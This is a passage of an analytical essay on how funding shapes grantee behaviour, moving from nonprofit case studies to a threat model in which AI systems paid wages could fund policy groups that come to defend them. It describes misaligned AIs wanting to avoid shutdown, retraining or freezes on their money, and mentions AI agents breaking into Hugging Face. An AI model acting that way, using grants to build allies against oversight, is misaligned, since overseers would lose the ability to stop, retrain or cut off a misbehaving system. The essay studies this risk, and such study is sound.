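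A funder can also intervene openly. The Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund (MALDEF), a civil rights organization, began in San Antonio in 1968 with money from the Ford Foundation. Around 1970, the foundation pressed it to move its headquarters out of Texas and change its leadership, and MALDEF did both. A historian can date those demands and ask who objected. If the institute's staff changed through turnover, a historian would find no such demand, and each hire might look reasonable on its own.

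### Coming to believe it

Staff who stay may change their minds too. A director who has softened three reports has to explain why to colleagues, and it is more comfortable to believe that the evidence was weak than that the institute was afraid. Emerson's "cost reduction" is one version of this change in belief. Beliefs probably change most easily where the evidence is ambiguous, because people can then adopt a convenient view without saying anything false.

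Critics often cite the American Academy of Pediatric Dentistry, an association of children's dentists, as an example. In March 2003, it announced a $1 million grant from the Coca-Cola Foundation. Its *AAPD Leadership Perspective on the AAPD Foundation's Collaboration with the Coca-Cola Foundation* describes the grant as an unrestricted gift for independent research, with no endorsements. According to Miller of PR Watch, the academy also told Reuters that Coca-Cola "will have no say-so" over the research.

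The argument that the gift changed the academy's views comes mainly from Michael Jacobson, who led the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a health advocacy group. He had urged the academy to refuse the money in a letter sent on 28 February, before the announcement (CSPI, 2003). In *Lifting the Veil of Secrecy from Industry Funding of Nonprofit Health Organizations*, Jacobson (2005) compares two statements. Before the gift, the academy had written that frequent consumption of sugars in any drink "can be a significant factor" in tooth decay. Afterwards, its president, David Curtis, said the evidence was "certainly not clear on the exact role" of soft drinks in children's oral disease. Bertrand and colleagues retell the case in much the same way.

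The two statements can both be true, since a factor can be significant even if its exact role is unclear. The first comes from a written policy, while the second is a remark to the Associated Press by a president whose organization was under attack. A change in the president's emphasis is still useful to a soft-drink company, but it is a much smaller change than one in the academy's beliefs.

New evidence could also have played a part. In its statement, the academy cites a 2002 trial by Roos and Donly, published before the gift, in which neither diet nor regular soft drinks made dental plaque acidic enough to dissolve enamel. The academy also warns against inferring cause and effect from trends, noting that tooth decay fell over 50 years in which people drank more soda and that this does not mean the two are related. The caution is sound, but the only study the academy cites is the reassuring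 one, perhaps because it was defending a deal it had already made.

The academy's later policies count against a lasting change of belief. The American Academy of Pediatric Dentistry's *Policy on Beverage Vending Machines in Schools*, in a marked-up revision from 2005, still connects sugary drinks with tooth decay and cites a report from Jacobson's organization. By 2017, the academy's *Policy on Snacks and Beverages Sold in Schools* associated soda with a higher risk of decay and recommended water instead of soft drinks. An academy that had come to doubt the harm would probably not have kept linking soda to decay, though a critic might say it diluted its advice by broadening one recommendation from soft drinks to everything in vending machines.

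Gratitude or the hope of more money would explain the episode at least as well as a change of belief. Jacobson himself writes that "a desire for more" usually guarantees good behaviour by recipients of corporate money. The academy had reason to want more, because it was about to start a campaign to raise $6 million and expected about nine-tenths of it to come from companies and their foundations. Later that year, the academy's name appeared on promotions for bottled water from a partnership that included Coca-Cola. Water & Wastes Digest reports that the academy denied endorsing the water and that Coca-Cola denied any connection with the grant.

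Other health organizations seem to have changed their behaviour more than their stated beliefs. The American Academy of Pediatrics took nearly $3 million from Coca-Cola over six years and continued to say that sugary drinks contribute to obesity. But its website called Coca-Cola a "distinguished" company, according to an article quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists. The charity Save the Children went further and stopped supporting soda taxes in 2010, after receiving more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo in 2009, according to Boston University's *Probing Soda Company Sponsorship of Health Groups*. The timing is suspicious, but the charity may have feared losing the money, felt grateful for it, or had separate reasons to stop.

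### What a denial is worth

Grantees usually deny that money affects them. When the telephone company AT&T was trying to buy its rival T-Mobile for $39 billion in 2011, several nonprofits that had recently received money from AT&T wrote to the regulator in support, though their work had no obvious connection to telephones. The Washington Post's *Some corporations use charitable donations to tilt regulations* (2019) quotes the director of one, the Asian Pacific Islander American Scholarship Fund: "No one leveraged me or anything." A homeless shelter in Louisiana, which had received $50,000 five months before it wrote, also said that the money had nothing to do with its comment.

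The scholarship fund's director may well have been telling the truth about not being leveraged. That would rule out an order and probably a bargain, but the director could still have hoped for another gift or felt grateful for the last one. People may also underestimate their own susceptibility. In a survey by Steinman and colleagues, cited by Malmendier and Schmidt, 39 percent of medical residents thought drug companies' gifts affected their own prescribing, while 84 percent thought they affected other doctors. In the gift experiment, however, decision makers judged their own choices accurately but expected others to serve their clients less well.

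A grantee's denial that its funder influences it is not evidence of influence. If critics counted both admissions and denials as evidence, treating the denials as self-deception, no grantee could ever clear itself. The claim that a funder influences its grantees is worth testing only if some observation would count against it.

The mechanisms lead to different predictions about a grantee that learns its grant will definitely end.

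| Mechanism | After the institute learns that renewal is impossible | What to look for while the grant lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | The effect stops almost at once | Milder reports as the renewal decision approaches |
| Gratitude | It fades, or turns into resentment | Help for the funder when the director has nothing to gain |
| Hiring and boards | It lasts until the people change | New staff and board members hold different views from those who left |
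| Changed belief | It may last for years | The same people change their views, even in private |

When grants run for two years, a researcher could test whether the institute anticipates what its funder wants by comparing reports from the months before it reapplies with reports from just after a renewal. Drafts would be better evidence than published reports because they show what the director removed. Minutes that record rejected topics would also help, since there are no reports to compare on topics the institute never takes up.

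To show that a funder had not influenced an institute, several things would all have to be true. The institute's views on questions that affect the funder would have to match those it recorded before the first grant, or have changed for reasons that also persuaded similar institutes without the money. It would have to publish findings unwelcome to the funder as often as before, without softening them between draft and publication. Its new staff would have to differ from its earlier staff no more than they do at unfunded institutes.

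Even then, a single grantee provides very little data. Suppose 40 percent of the institute's reports used to contain something its funder would dislike, and the grant reduced this to 20 percent. A researcher would need about 80 reports from before the grant and 80 from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level. At ten reports a year, the institute would take 16 years to publish that many. Finding no difference after two or three years would therefore not rule out an effect this large.

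A single decision that puts a grant at risk can be more informative than many ordinary reports. If the director published a report in favour of freezing AI-held money a month before the renewal decision, anticipation of that decision clearly would not have controlled the report. The trustees could learn more about grantees as a group by choosing winners at random from equally suitable applicants and guaranteeing half of the winners ten years of money whatever they published. If the winners without a guarantee published milder reports than those with one, the most likely reason would be that they were anticipating renewal decisions. A difference between guaranteed winners and losing applicants would have to come from something else the money did, such as creating gratitude, paying for new staff or changing people's minds.

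## When a grantee needs its funder to survive

A director who risks an institute's next grant by publishing an unwelcome report may still defend the funder against a law that would take away the funder's money. Under such a law, the institute would lose every later grant from that funder, however careful its reports had been.

### What makes a grantee an ally

The simplest way for a grantee to become an allied organization, one whose own interests lead it to act for its funder, is to rely on a grant it cannot replace. The grantee is then harmed if the funder loses its money or legal standing or ceases to exist, so it has a reason to defend the funder without being asked.

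The bill to freeze all money held on behalf of AI systems would cost the institute $600,000 a year if other funders replaced a quarter of its $800,000 grant. If the director thinks that testifying against the bill would lower its chance of passing from 30 to 28 percent, the testimony would be worth 0.02 × $600,000 = $12,000 a year to the institute for as long as the grants would have continued. It might cost $5,000 in staff time. If other funders would replace 90 percent of the grant, the same testimony would be worth only $1,600 a year, and the director might not testify.

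Defending the funder can also harm the institute in ways that are harder to estimate. Legislators may trust the institute less once they learn who pays it, and its other donors may favour the freeze. The director may also think the bill is good for the public and support it even though it would hurt the institute. In that case the institute has an interest in defending its funder but is not an ally, because it does not act on that interest.

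A funder with many grantees may get less help than it wants. If 20 organizations each stood to lose $600,000, the testimony would be worth $240,000 a year to them together, but each director would count only their own organization's $12,000. Each might leave the work to the others unless they could share the cost through an association.

Grants may also continue after the funder loses its legal standing or ceases to exist. If a court ruled that an AI may not direct a trust, the trustees might go on paying the same grantees. If the trust deed divided the remaining money among current grantees once the developer shut the AI down, the institute would receive a windfall from a shutdown. A grantee's interest is in continuing to receive money, so it has a reason to protect the funder only if the money depends on the funder's legal standing or existence.

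An ally looks much like an organization that agrees with its funder, at least from the outside. A second bill that froze only a different AI's money would help tell them apart. An institute that believed in property rights for AI systems would oppose both bills, while a mere ally would oppose only the one that threatened its grant. An institute acting out of gratitude would still help after the final payment, when it had nothing left to protect. A funder that secretly controlled the institute could also get its help on matters that didn't affect the institute's income, which an ally would have no reason to give. Anticipatory compliance works only if the funder will notice what the grantee does, whereas an ally gains from defeating the freeze even if the funder never learns who testified.

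### Government money and political activity

Most of the evidence on whether grantees behave like this concerns governments. Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz (2004) report in *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?* that governments supplied 37 percent of American nonprofits' revenue in 1997, up from 31 percent in 1977. A nonprofit that runs a public programme loses out if legislators cut it, so it has a reason to defend the programme's budget. Governments seldom face threats to their legal standing or existence, so this evidence bears only on whether grantees defend a funder's money.

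Chaves and colleagues describe how government funding could make nonprofits either less or more politically active. Nonprofits may keep quiet because they fear losing their grants, because managing the grants takes up time they used to spend on politics, or because they misunderstand the law. In a survey from 2000 that the article cites, 68 percent of nonprofit executives wrongly believed that an organization with government money may not lobby at all. But public money also gives nonprofits something to lobby for. Some San Francisco nonprofits brought hundreds of elderly or disabled clients to legislative hearings to press for more funding. A government may also depend on the few organizations able to deliver a service, which makes it less likely to punish them for speaking out.

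To find out which forces are stronger, Chaves and colleagues used two data sets. One was a 1998 survey of 1,236 American religious congregations, about 3 percent of which received government money for social services. Of the congregations with government money, 59 percent took part in at least one of eight political activities, such as registering voters or lobbying officials, compared with 41 percent of the others. Congregations that are active in their communities might both seek grants and engage in politics, so the researchers controlled for community involvement, size, religious tradition and many other factors. Congregations with government money were still more likely to take part in each of the eight activities, and four of the differences were statistically significant. Their odds of organizing or joining a demonstration, for example, were about three and a half times as high.

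The other data set covers nonprofits in Minneapolis and St. Paul from 1980 to 1994, beginning with 229 organizations and ending with 156. Between 1992 and 1994, 40 percent of those with government money lobbied, compared with 17 percent of those without. After controls, which in most periods included earlier lobbying, three of the twelve estimates of government money's effect on lobbying were significantly positive and the other nine were indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also tested whether lobbying brought in government money, and only 5 of 24 estimates supported this.

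These results are strong evidence that government grants don't generally make nonprofits withdraw from politics, but weaker evidence about organizations that could not survive without their funder. Only seven congregations in the survey got more than 10 percent of their income from government, and none got more than 27 percent. In Minneapolis and St. Paul, between 15 and 20 percent of the organizations got more than two-thirds of their income from government. The researchers found no consistent sign that the effect was different for highly dependent organizations, but they acknowledge that they may have had too few of them to detect a difference.

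Later research has mostly found similar results. In *Fear the Government?* (2016), Lu combined 218 estimates from 38 studies and found a slight positive association between the government funding a nonprofit receives and the amount of advocacy it does. Pooling studies makes the estimate more precise but doesn't show what causes the association. For example, nonprofits that are good at dealing with officials may be better at both winning grants and lobbying.

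Chaves and colleagues did not know what the nonprofits were asking for in the activity they counted. They say that government money might suppress public-spirited advocacy but not self-interested advocacy. They also doubt that anyone can separate the two cleanly, since a larger grant for a shelter means more beds for homeless people. But the content matters a great deal for an allied organization. A nonprofit that used to criticize a housing department and now lobbies to protect the department's budget is just as active as before and much more useful to the department.

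### Silenced or redirected

In *Keeping the Lights On* (2012), a qualitative study of advocacy by nonprofits that serve homeless people, Mosley found that managers with government funding were highly motivated to advocate because they hoped to secure that funding. They mainly sought to obtain resources and promote their own organizations, and less often to change policy or represent their clients. They also rejected confrontational methods because they wanted officials to see them as legitimate partners.

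The way the US government distributes housing money may encourage grantees to defend their funding together. Since 1995, the federal housing department has required providers of homeless services to form joint bodies, called Continuums of Care, and to submit a single application for its funds, according to the University of Chicago Crown School's *Exploring the Disconnect between Policy Makers and Service Providers*. Providers therefore already meet to discuss the money they all rely on. If someone threatened that money, providers would face one less obstacle to a joint defence, because they would not have to build an association from nothing.

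A funder can make a grantee say less or ask for different things. Many studies cannot distinguish these effects. Suppose a charity for homeless people makes ten public statements a year before it receives a government grant. Eight criticize the government's housing policy and two ask for more money for shelters. The table shows three ways these statements could change after the grant.

| Statements a year | Before the grant | Silenced | Redirected | More active |
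|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism of housing policy | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Requests for shelter money | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 12 | 18 |

A survey that asked whether the charity did any advocacy would get the same answer in every column. A count of statements would reveal the silencing, but redirection would look like an increase in advocacy, even though the charity had dropped three-quarters of its criticism. So the positive results from the United States could include many redirected organizations or none.

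Chaves and colleagues cite Harris's research on Chicago during the civil rights movement, when some major African American churches stayed fairly passive because they depended on money that Mayor Richard Daley controlled. Such patronage may stop an organization from criticizing the patron and also get the same organization to hold rallies or register voters for the patron's side.

European evidence looks more like silencing at first. Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire (2016), in *Does government funding depoliticize non-governmental organizations?*, used the register in which organizations that want to influence the European Union (EU) report their budgets and lobbying costs. Of the 781 NGOs with government money, 521 reported some spending on lobbying. But NGOs that relied more on public money spent a smaller share of their budgets on it. Their model predicts that an NGO with no government money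 spends 36.4 percent of its budget on lobbying, and one funded entirely by government spends 26.7 percent. When only money from national governments is counted, the predicted share falls from 35 to 23.3 percent. Money from the EU itself made no significant difference.

Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire attribute the fall mainly to NGOs' fear that governments will withdraw their support. They reject the alternative explanation that outspoken NGOs avoid government money, because an NGO's field of work mattered less than its funding. But field of work is a rough guide to outspokenness, since a cautious environmental group and a radical one fall into the same category. The fall may also occur because governments tie much of their money to particular services. If two NGOs had equal budgets, the one with more public money would then have less left for lobbying, even if neither feared losing government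 support.

The register could also miss the kind of advocacy that Mosley found. It covers only attempts to influence EU institutions, so an NGO that switched from lobbying them to lobbying its own national government would seem to have become quieter. Efforts to promote the organization or secure its funding count only if the NGO directs them at a specific policy or decision. Some NGOs that seem quiet in these figures may therefore have redirected their advocacy towards the government that funds them.

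Other studies found changes in tone. *Trading Voice for Viability?* (Suykens, Hvenmark and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 779 nonprofits in three welfare states and found that they were more likely to refrain from criticizing the government that funded them if they faced more competition for resources and if the government judged them by measured outputs. This is more direct evidence of silencing than a fall in lobbying costs, because the survey asked about criticism of the funder in particular. *Advocacy on a Tightrope* (Carré, Oosterlynck and colleagues) found that Flemish nonprofits cooperate with officials more often than they confront them, and that public funding helps explain the choice. In the report *Civil Voices*, Australian NGOs said that they "self-silence" for fear of their funders, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2017).

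The most recent American evidence weakens the case for both silencing and redirection. Kim, Macindoe and Faulk (2025), in *How Revenue Sources Impact Nonprofit Advocacy*, sorted 19 kinds of political engagement into three groups: working in partnership with government, adding to what government does, and acting as its adversary. Nonprofits with a larger share of income from government did more of all three. Under redirection, the adversarial kind should fall while the friendlier kinds rise, so this result fits the last column of the table better. But an adversarial campaign could still be about money, such as a protest against a cut to the organization's own programme.

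Kim and colleagues also report that access to government funding mattered more for advocacy than how heavily an organization relied on it. This fits poorly with the idea of an allied organization, because if nonprofits lobbied to protect money they could not replace, those that relied on it most should lobby the most. It fits better with the view that public money gives nonprofits staff and contacts, which they can use for many purposes. However, the share of a nonprofit's income that comes from government is only a rough measure of dependence.

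*Between Decorporatization and Contract-Based Governance* (2026) reports a similar pattern in surveys of Norwegian national voluntary organizations from 1983 and 2013. Organizations that received more public money were more likely to be in contact with parliament, the cabinet or the ministries, and this link was stronger in 2013. Organizations that got a larger share of their budget from public money were also more likely to have such contact, but that link did not change. Among organizations that had contact, funding made little difference to how often they had it. The surveys recorded whom organizations contacted but not what they said, so some may simply have been calling a ministry about their grants. The response rate also fell from 68.4 percent in 1983 to 27.5 percent in 2013.

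Together, these studies make it unlikely that government money usually silences nonprofits, although it seems to make some of them less outspoken, particularly where they compete for it. The money could plausibly also redirect them towards defending their income, but the evidence for this is limited because it comes mostly from case studies.

Even a redirected nonprofit may not be defending its funder. A shelter that asks the housing department for a larger grant is bargaining against the department, but the two become allies when both ask the legislature to raise the department's budget. Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire note that agencies and NGOs with an interest in the same programme may lobby for it together.

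Grantees may also defend the money against the people who hand it out. In 2003, while the US Congress was debating the future of Head Start, a federal preschool programme, the association of Head Start providers encouraged its members to speak out against parts of the plan. Chaves and colleagues recount that a federal official then warned the providers that the law restricted their political activities. The association's president replied that they could express their views as long as they did not use federal funds to do so. Wanting to protect the programme that paid them set some providers against the officials who ran it. An institute that depended on an AI's trust could fight to preserve the trust while caring little about what the AI wanted.

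### Newsrooms that take OpenAI's money

No organization is known to depend on an AI system's own money, but some now receive money from the companies that build AI. Tofel (2026) writes in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* that OpenAI has become the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. Tofel used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica. By his count, OpenAI has given US newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, much more than Microsoft or Google, plus further one-off gifts. Much of the money passed through two intermediaries, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute for Journalism.

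Tofel believes OpenAI treats the grants largely as marketing and may hope to blunt demands for regulation or taxes. He trusts editors to stay independent because he has seen it many times, but he thinks larger grants make it more tempting not to criticize the giver. He urges newsrooms that take the money to spend a comparable amount on holding AI companies to account, and to tell readers where the money came from even when it arrived through an intermediary.

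It is unclear whether any newsroom depends on OpenAI. If 100 newsrooms had shared the $25 million equally over three years, each would have received about $83,000 a year, which could pay for a reporter or a software project. A small local newsroom might struggle to replace that money, while a large one would hardly miss it. Tofel advises all of them to assume that the money will stop. Facebook was once a significant funder of news but no longer is. In his view, Google largely withdrew after it received too little gratitude and saw more support for regulation, especially in Canada. If publishers were among those who supported regulation, Google's grants had not made them allies.

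News organizations also have a strong interest that conflicts with OpenAI's. They accuse it of building its models partly from their articles without paying, and OpenAI argues in court that it was entitled to use them. A newsroom might lose an $83,000 grant if OpenAI failed, but it might gain far more if the courts made AI companies pay for articles. A funder can count on a grantee's support only when the grantee has nothing larger at stake than the grant.

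Tofel's article is a small piece of evidence against the idea that AI money buys loyalty. He has done occasional consulting for both intermediaries, so he has something to lose by offending their donor, yet he calls regulation and taxation of AI companies urgently necessary. However, the example of one consultant with an established reputation shows little about how a small newsroom that is short of money would behave.

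### AI safety groups and the value of AI companies

AI safety organizations are a harder case, because their work includes judging the companies that new donations may come from. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), an article for The Next Web, sets out the charge against them. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside organizations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. The foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects wealth from AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public as planned.

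Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is becoming a "derivative" of their valuations, meaning that its funding will rise and fall with their share prices. If so, a safety group could have a reason to want those prices to stay high, even if it had never taken money from the companies. A report that led to strict regulation might reduce the fortunes that would fund the group's next grant.

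The forecast supports only part of this charge. The $40 billion is a projection for all of American philanthropy, including hospitals and universities, and safety groups might receive a small part of it. Redwood Research also received its grant before the listings the forecast depends on. The charge is about where future money may come from, and it would apply most clearly to a group that had already hired staff because it expected donations from AI shareholders.

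A grantee's financial interest in its funder could leave ordinary criticism unaffected and still influence the few decisions that threaten the whole industry. Suppose a safety group expects $2 million a year from people whose wealth is in one AI company, and thinks a critical report would lower the company's value by 0.1 percent. If donations fell in proportion, the report would cost the group $2,000 a year, which is too little to influence anyone. Campaigning for a law that would halve the company's value could cost the group $1 million a year.

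Private donors worry Tofel less than companies do. He expects AI wealth to produce a lot of individual giving, and thinks the number of donors and their different motives will protect grantees. This works well against pressure from any one donor. A grantee with ten donors who each give $80,000 can offend one and lose only a tenth of the money. But if all ten hold their wealth in shares of the same two companies and cut their giving in proportion when it falls, the grantee would lose $400,000 in a year if the share prices halved. Having many donors therefore does little to remove the grantee's interest in the companies' success.

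Public attacks on AI companies by safety groups would be evidence against the charge, but some would be stronger evidence than others. A group whose donors own no AI shares risks none of its income by calling for strict regulation. The same call from a group that depends on donations from AI shareholders would show that the group had put its views ahead of its income. Criticism of one company is also weak evidence if the donors have invested in a rival, which might gain from the criticism.

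### Evaluators who need access to models

Some organizations need access to AI companies' systems, which no donor can supply. An evaluator that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour needs the developer's permission to test one before its release. All three of Pfeffer and Salancik's conditions for dependence can then hold: the evaluator cannot do the work without access, the developer decides who gets it, and nobody else can provide the same model. Money from an independent foundation doesn't remove this dependence. Stan reports that in the Hugging Face case, Coefficient Giving funded Redwood Research, but OpenAI brought Redwood into the investigation.

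An evaluator that relies on such invitations has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. It might soften the wording of a report or leave out a detail the developer objects to. This would be silencing, but it would not make the evaluator an ally, because an evaluator that works with five developers could survive the collapse of one. On some questions, its interests also oppose theirs. For example, a law that forced developers to admit evaluators would give it secure access to the models, but the developers would lose control over who examines them.

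The developer needs the evaluator as well, though usually less. An outside investigation reassures the public only if people believe the investigators would have reported bad news, so an evaluator that never criticized anyone would soon be of little use to the company that invited it. That gives some bargaining power to a well-known evaluator, but much less to a new one with no reputation and several competitors for the same invitation.

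An evaluator might build its whole operation around one developer's systems. Its staff may know only that developer's tools, and its tests may run only on that developer's models. If a regulator then proposed to shut those models down, the evaluator would be among the first experts the regulator asked for advice, and it would lose most of its work if the shutdown went ahead.

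## The argument about an AI funder, premise by premise

An evaluator that builds its work around one developer's models depends on a company. For recurring grants from an AI system to turn nonprofits into that system's allies, and for this to be dangerous, five things would have to be true:

1. The AI has enough money to matter to the organizations it supports.
2. It gives to the same organizations repeatedly.
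3. Those organizations cannot easily replace the money.
4. They move towards the AI's interests.
5. The resulting organizations weaken human oversight of AI.

The argument fails if any premise is false, though a premise may hold for only some AIs and grantees. The premises also affect each other. For example, an AI with more money could fund a larger share of a small field, which would make its grants harder to replace.

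### Enough money to matter

Forethought's example wage of about 10 cents a day comes to about $36.50 a year, which would not influence any nonprofit. But a developer might run many copies of a model. A million copies on that wage would together receive about $36.5 million a year, enough for 45 grants of $800,000.

A million copies would imply a very large business. *Risk-Averse AIs* converts the wage into about 1.2 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that a model produces), roughly 0.1 percent of what leading companies charged for their best models in 2026. At those prices, copies earning $36.5 million in wages would do about $36.5 billion worth of work. The developer could pay more than the minimum, as the paper advises. At 100 times the minimum, 10,000 copies would earn the same total.

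Whether the copies would pool their pay depends on what they care about. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes two extremes. With "equal caring", a copy is indifferent between getting $5 itself and having $5 go to another copy of the same model. With "zero caring", it places no value on the other copy's $5. Because developers may not know which is true, the paper recommends paying every copy. But with equal caring, paying a single copy 10 cents a day would have kept all of them from rebelling, so the copies most willing to pool their pay would receive a million times more than was needed.

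Copies that cared only about their own accounts would have less reason to pool their money. They might all want a law protecting such accounts, but each would benefit from the law whether or not it had contributed, just as each grantee benefits from the others' testimony. However, copies of one model would probably reason alike, so a copy might expect the others to hold back if it did, and so it might contribute after all.

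Training an AI to be risk-averse would make it less likely to buy influence. With the utility function in Forethought's example, $394 provides 98 percent of the utility that any amount of money could. According to the paper, such an AI would avoid risky investments so consistently that it could hardly grow its wealth. A grant meant to buy political influence is also risky, because the freeze might pass anyway. Supporting a charity whose work the AI values for its own sake would be safer, so if the training succeeded, most grants might go to causes such as animal welfare. An animal charity could still become an ally, because it would need the money regardless of why the AI gave it.

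Trustees would also have to allow the pooling. Forethought's argument that wages are safe depends on the wages being small. It compares the developer to a dictator who gives his generals expensive wine. The generals already command troops, so the wine hardly helps them stage a coup, but it may make them less keen to try. The comparison works for a wage of 10 cents a day, but much less well for a fund of $36.5 million a year. Trustees who checked each request separately might approve 45 ordinary grants without seeing a problem. If they added up the requests from all copies of a model, they would see that they were running a sizeable foundation and might refuse.

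Some misaligned AIs would have no use for a foundation. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that many unintended preferences, such as a wish for a high score on each task, may take few resources to satisfy. A developer could give the AI that score.

If developers paid wages on this scale, an AI could plausibly have enough money to support dozens of policy groups. The trustees would mostly determine whether it could spend the money that way.

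### Giving repeatedly

The deals that Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris proposed would be a poor source of recurring grants, because most of the money would stay in escrow until society had stabilized. Four consecutive two-year grants to the institute would total $6.4 million. If the trustees released a tenth of a donation early, the developer would have to donate $64 million to fund this one grantee.

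An early AI would also be in use only briefly. Redwood Research expects more capable successors to replace it, and they may not share its goals. If training in effect picks a goal at random from the many compatible with good performance, two misaligned models will rarely end up with the same one. Even if both cared about their own welfare, the first would gain nothing from the second looking after itself. Developers could make shared goals even less likely by changing the training data between models.

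Models can become outdated within a single grant term. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) used three AI assistants to write research plans in mid-2025 for *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*. All three assistants were out of date by the time the team submitted the study about a year later.

However, the funder's money can remain after the model goes out of use. Under the Redwood Research proposal, the foundation that held the money would also make sure someone stored the AI's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The trustees could keep renewing grants under the AI's standing instructions, or run the AI again to ask what it wanted. The proposal also favours paying an AI immediately when it can immediately show that its behaviour has improved. Wages would arrive regularly for as long as the model was in use.

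Under standing instructions, the trustees would eventually make most of the decisions. Five years after the AI's retirement, a director who wanted a renewal would care more about the trustees' opinions than the AI's. The institute would still have a reason to defend the money, but it would be less clear that the institute depended on an AI.

An AI that expected to be replaced might also prefer to give everything away at once. If it gave the institute a $20 million endowment that earned 4 percent a year, the institute would have its $800,000 every year without applying again. The director might feel grateful, but a later freeze on AI-held money would cost the institute nothing. The institute would stay dependent only if the AI held money back, whether out of caution or to keep it dependent.

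A funder that renews its grants must also want roughly the same things each time. In a small trial of a method for finding out what an AI wants, Redwood Research offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice of two rewards. In one attempt, the model reluctantly chose a $50 donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people, with another $5 for completing the task. In the other, it rejected both options. A nonprofit could not plan a budget around answers this inconsistent, though two attempts with one model are very little evidence.

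The premise that an AI would give repeatedly is therefore weaker than the first. It would be most plausible if an AI earned wages for years, or if trustees kept following its wishes after its retirement.

### Replacing the money in small and large fields

The money is harder to replace if other funders give little in the same field, or if all the grantees lose their grants rather than just one. Suppose an AI makes 45 grants of $800,000 a year, a total of $36 million. The table shows how much more other funders would have to give to replace that money in a small field and in a large one.

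| Field | Given by other funders each year | Increase needed to replace one grant | Increase needed to replace all 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, such as policy on AI property | $40 million | 2 percent | 90 percent |
| Large, such as animal welfare | $4 billion | 0.02 percent | 0.9 percent |

The amounts are invented, but they show why grantees worry more about a threat to the funder than about a threat to a single grant. If the AI declined to renew only the institute's grant, the director could look for another funder in either field. If a freeze stopped all 45 grants at once, the director would be competing with 44 other organizations for the same replacement money. In the small field, most of them would probably have to shrink or close.

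The number of other funders matters, as well as how much they give. If three funders understood the institute's subject and each had a one in five chance of taking it on, the institute would have a 49 percent chance of finding at least one. With 30 such funders, it would almost certainly find one. Funders in a small field also tend to know each other, so one refusal may lead to others.

Grants from an AI could make a field more dependent on it over time. A new organization started with one of these grants might never have had another funder. Older funders might also decide that the field had enough money and stop funding it. But dependence could instead fall if the institute spent part of its grant on raising money elsewhere.

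This premise is most plausible for the organizations where it would matter most. Legislators considering a freeze on AI-held money would consult the few organizations that study the subject, and these organizations would find the AI's money hardest to replace. An animal charity could replace its grant more easily, and legislators would be less likely to consult it.

### Knowing what the AI wants

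A director cannot deliberately serve interests that nobody has revealed. If an AI secretly wanted paperclips, it might oppose a tariff on steel, but its grantees would have no way to know that.

Other interests are easy to infer because almost any AI with goals would have them. *Risk-Averse AIs* uses the standard term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that nearly every goal gives an agent a reason to survive, acquire resources and avoid modification. A director who knew only that the funder was an AI could guess its position on several decisions:

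| Decision | What the AI would probably want | Could a grantee guess? |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing money held for AI systems | No freeze | Yes |
| Shutting the model down | To keep running | Yes |
| Retraining models that have unintended goals | No retraining | Probably |
| A tariff on steel | Depends on its goal | No |
| Standards for school software | Depends on its goal | No |

The institute would not need to guess to become an ally, because the freeze would cost it $600,000 a year. A shutdown would give it a similar reason to act only if it also ended the institute's grant.

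The fourth premise is therefore false if it means that grantees would come to serve whatever the AI wanted. It is plausible if it is limited to a few decisions about AI systems' money and survival. Those are some of the most important decisions for human oversight, since the main ways to control a misbehaving system are to stop it, retrain it or cut off its resources.

### How an AI would choose its grantees

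An AI could also change a field by choosing which organizations grow. Language models already help with such choices. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) reports that the Spanish funder La Caixa uses them to sort applications, and that human experts quickly review those with the lowest scores. However, according to Liu and colleagues, the US National Institutes of Health prohibits reviewers from using generative AI to assess applications.

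Language models tend to prefer text that language models wrote. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each had one description by a human and others by models. A model saw a human's description and a model's description of the same item and chose which to recommend. It made each comparison twice, in opposite orders. Human judges also chose between such pairs, without knowing who had written each description. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

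| Items | Chosen by models | Chosen by humans |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89 percent | 36 percent |
| Scientific papers | 78 percent | 61 percent |
| Films | 70 percent | 58 percent |

The human figures matter because GPT-4 might simply have written better descriptions, in which case people should have preferred them about as often as the models did. For products they didn't, although there were only 13 human judges, six for each type of item. Humans and models chose film summaries written by an older model, GPT-3.5, about equally often. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), a response to a published critique, points out that experts typically write product listings and abstracts like those in the study. Careless human writing is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

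If each model preferred its own writing, an applicant could gain an advantage by using the same model as the funder. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested for such a preference in 21,828 of the choices from *AI–AI bias*. After allowing for how attractive each model's writing was and how much each judge favoured AI text, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so the true figure could be zero. The test had a 97 percent chance of detecting a five-point preference, but could easily have missed one of two or three points. If one model favours a text, the others therefore seem likely to favour it too.

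Individual choices also often depended on which text came first. In the 27 sets of choices where the records show the order, this was typically true of about 40 percent of the comparisons. An AI funder that compared applications in pairs could reject a good organization because of the order in which it read them.

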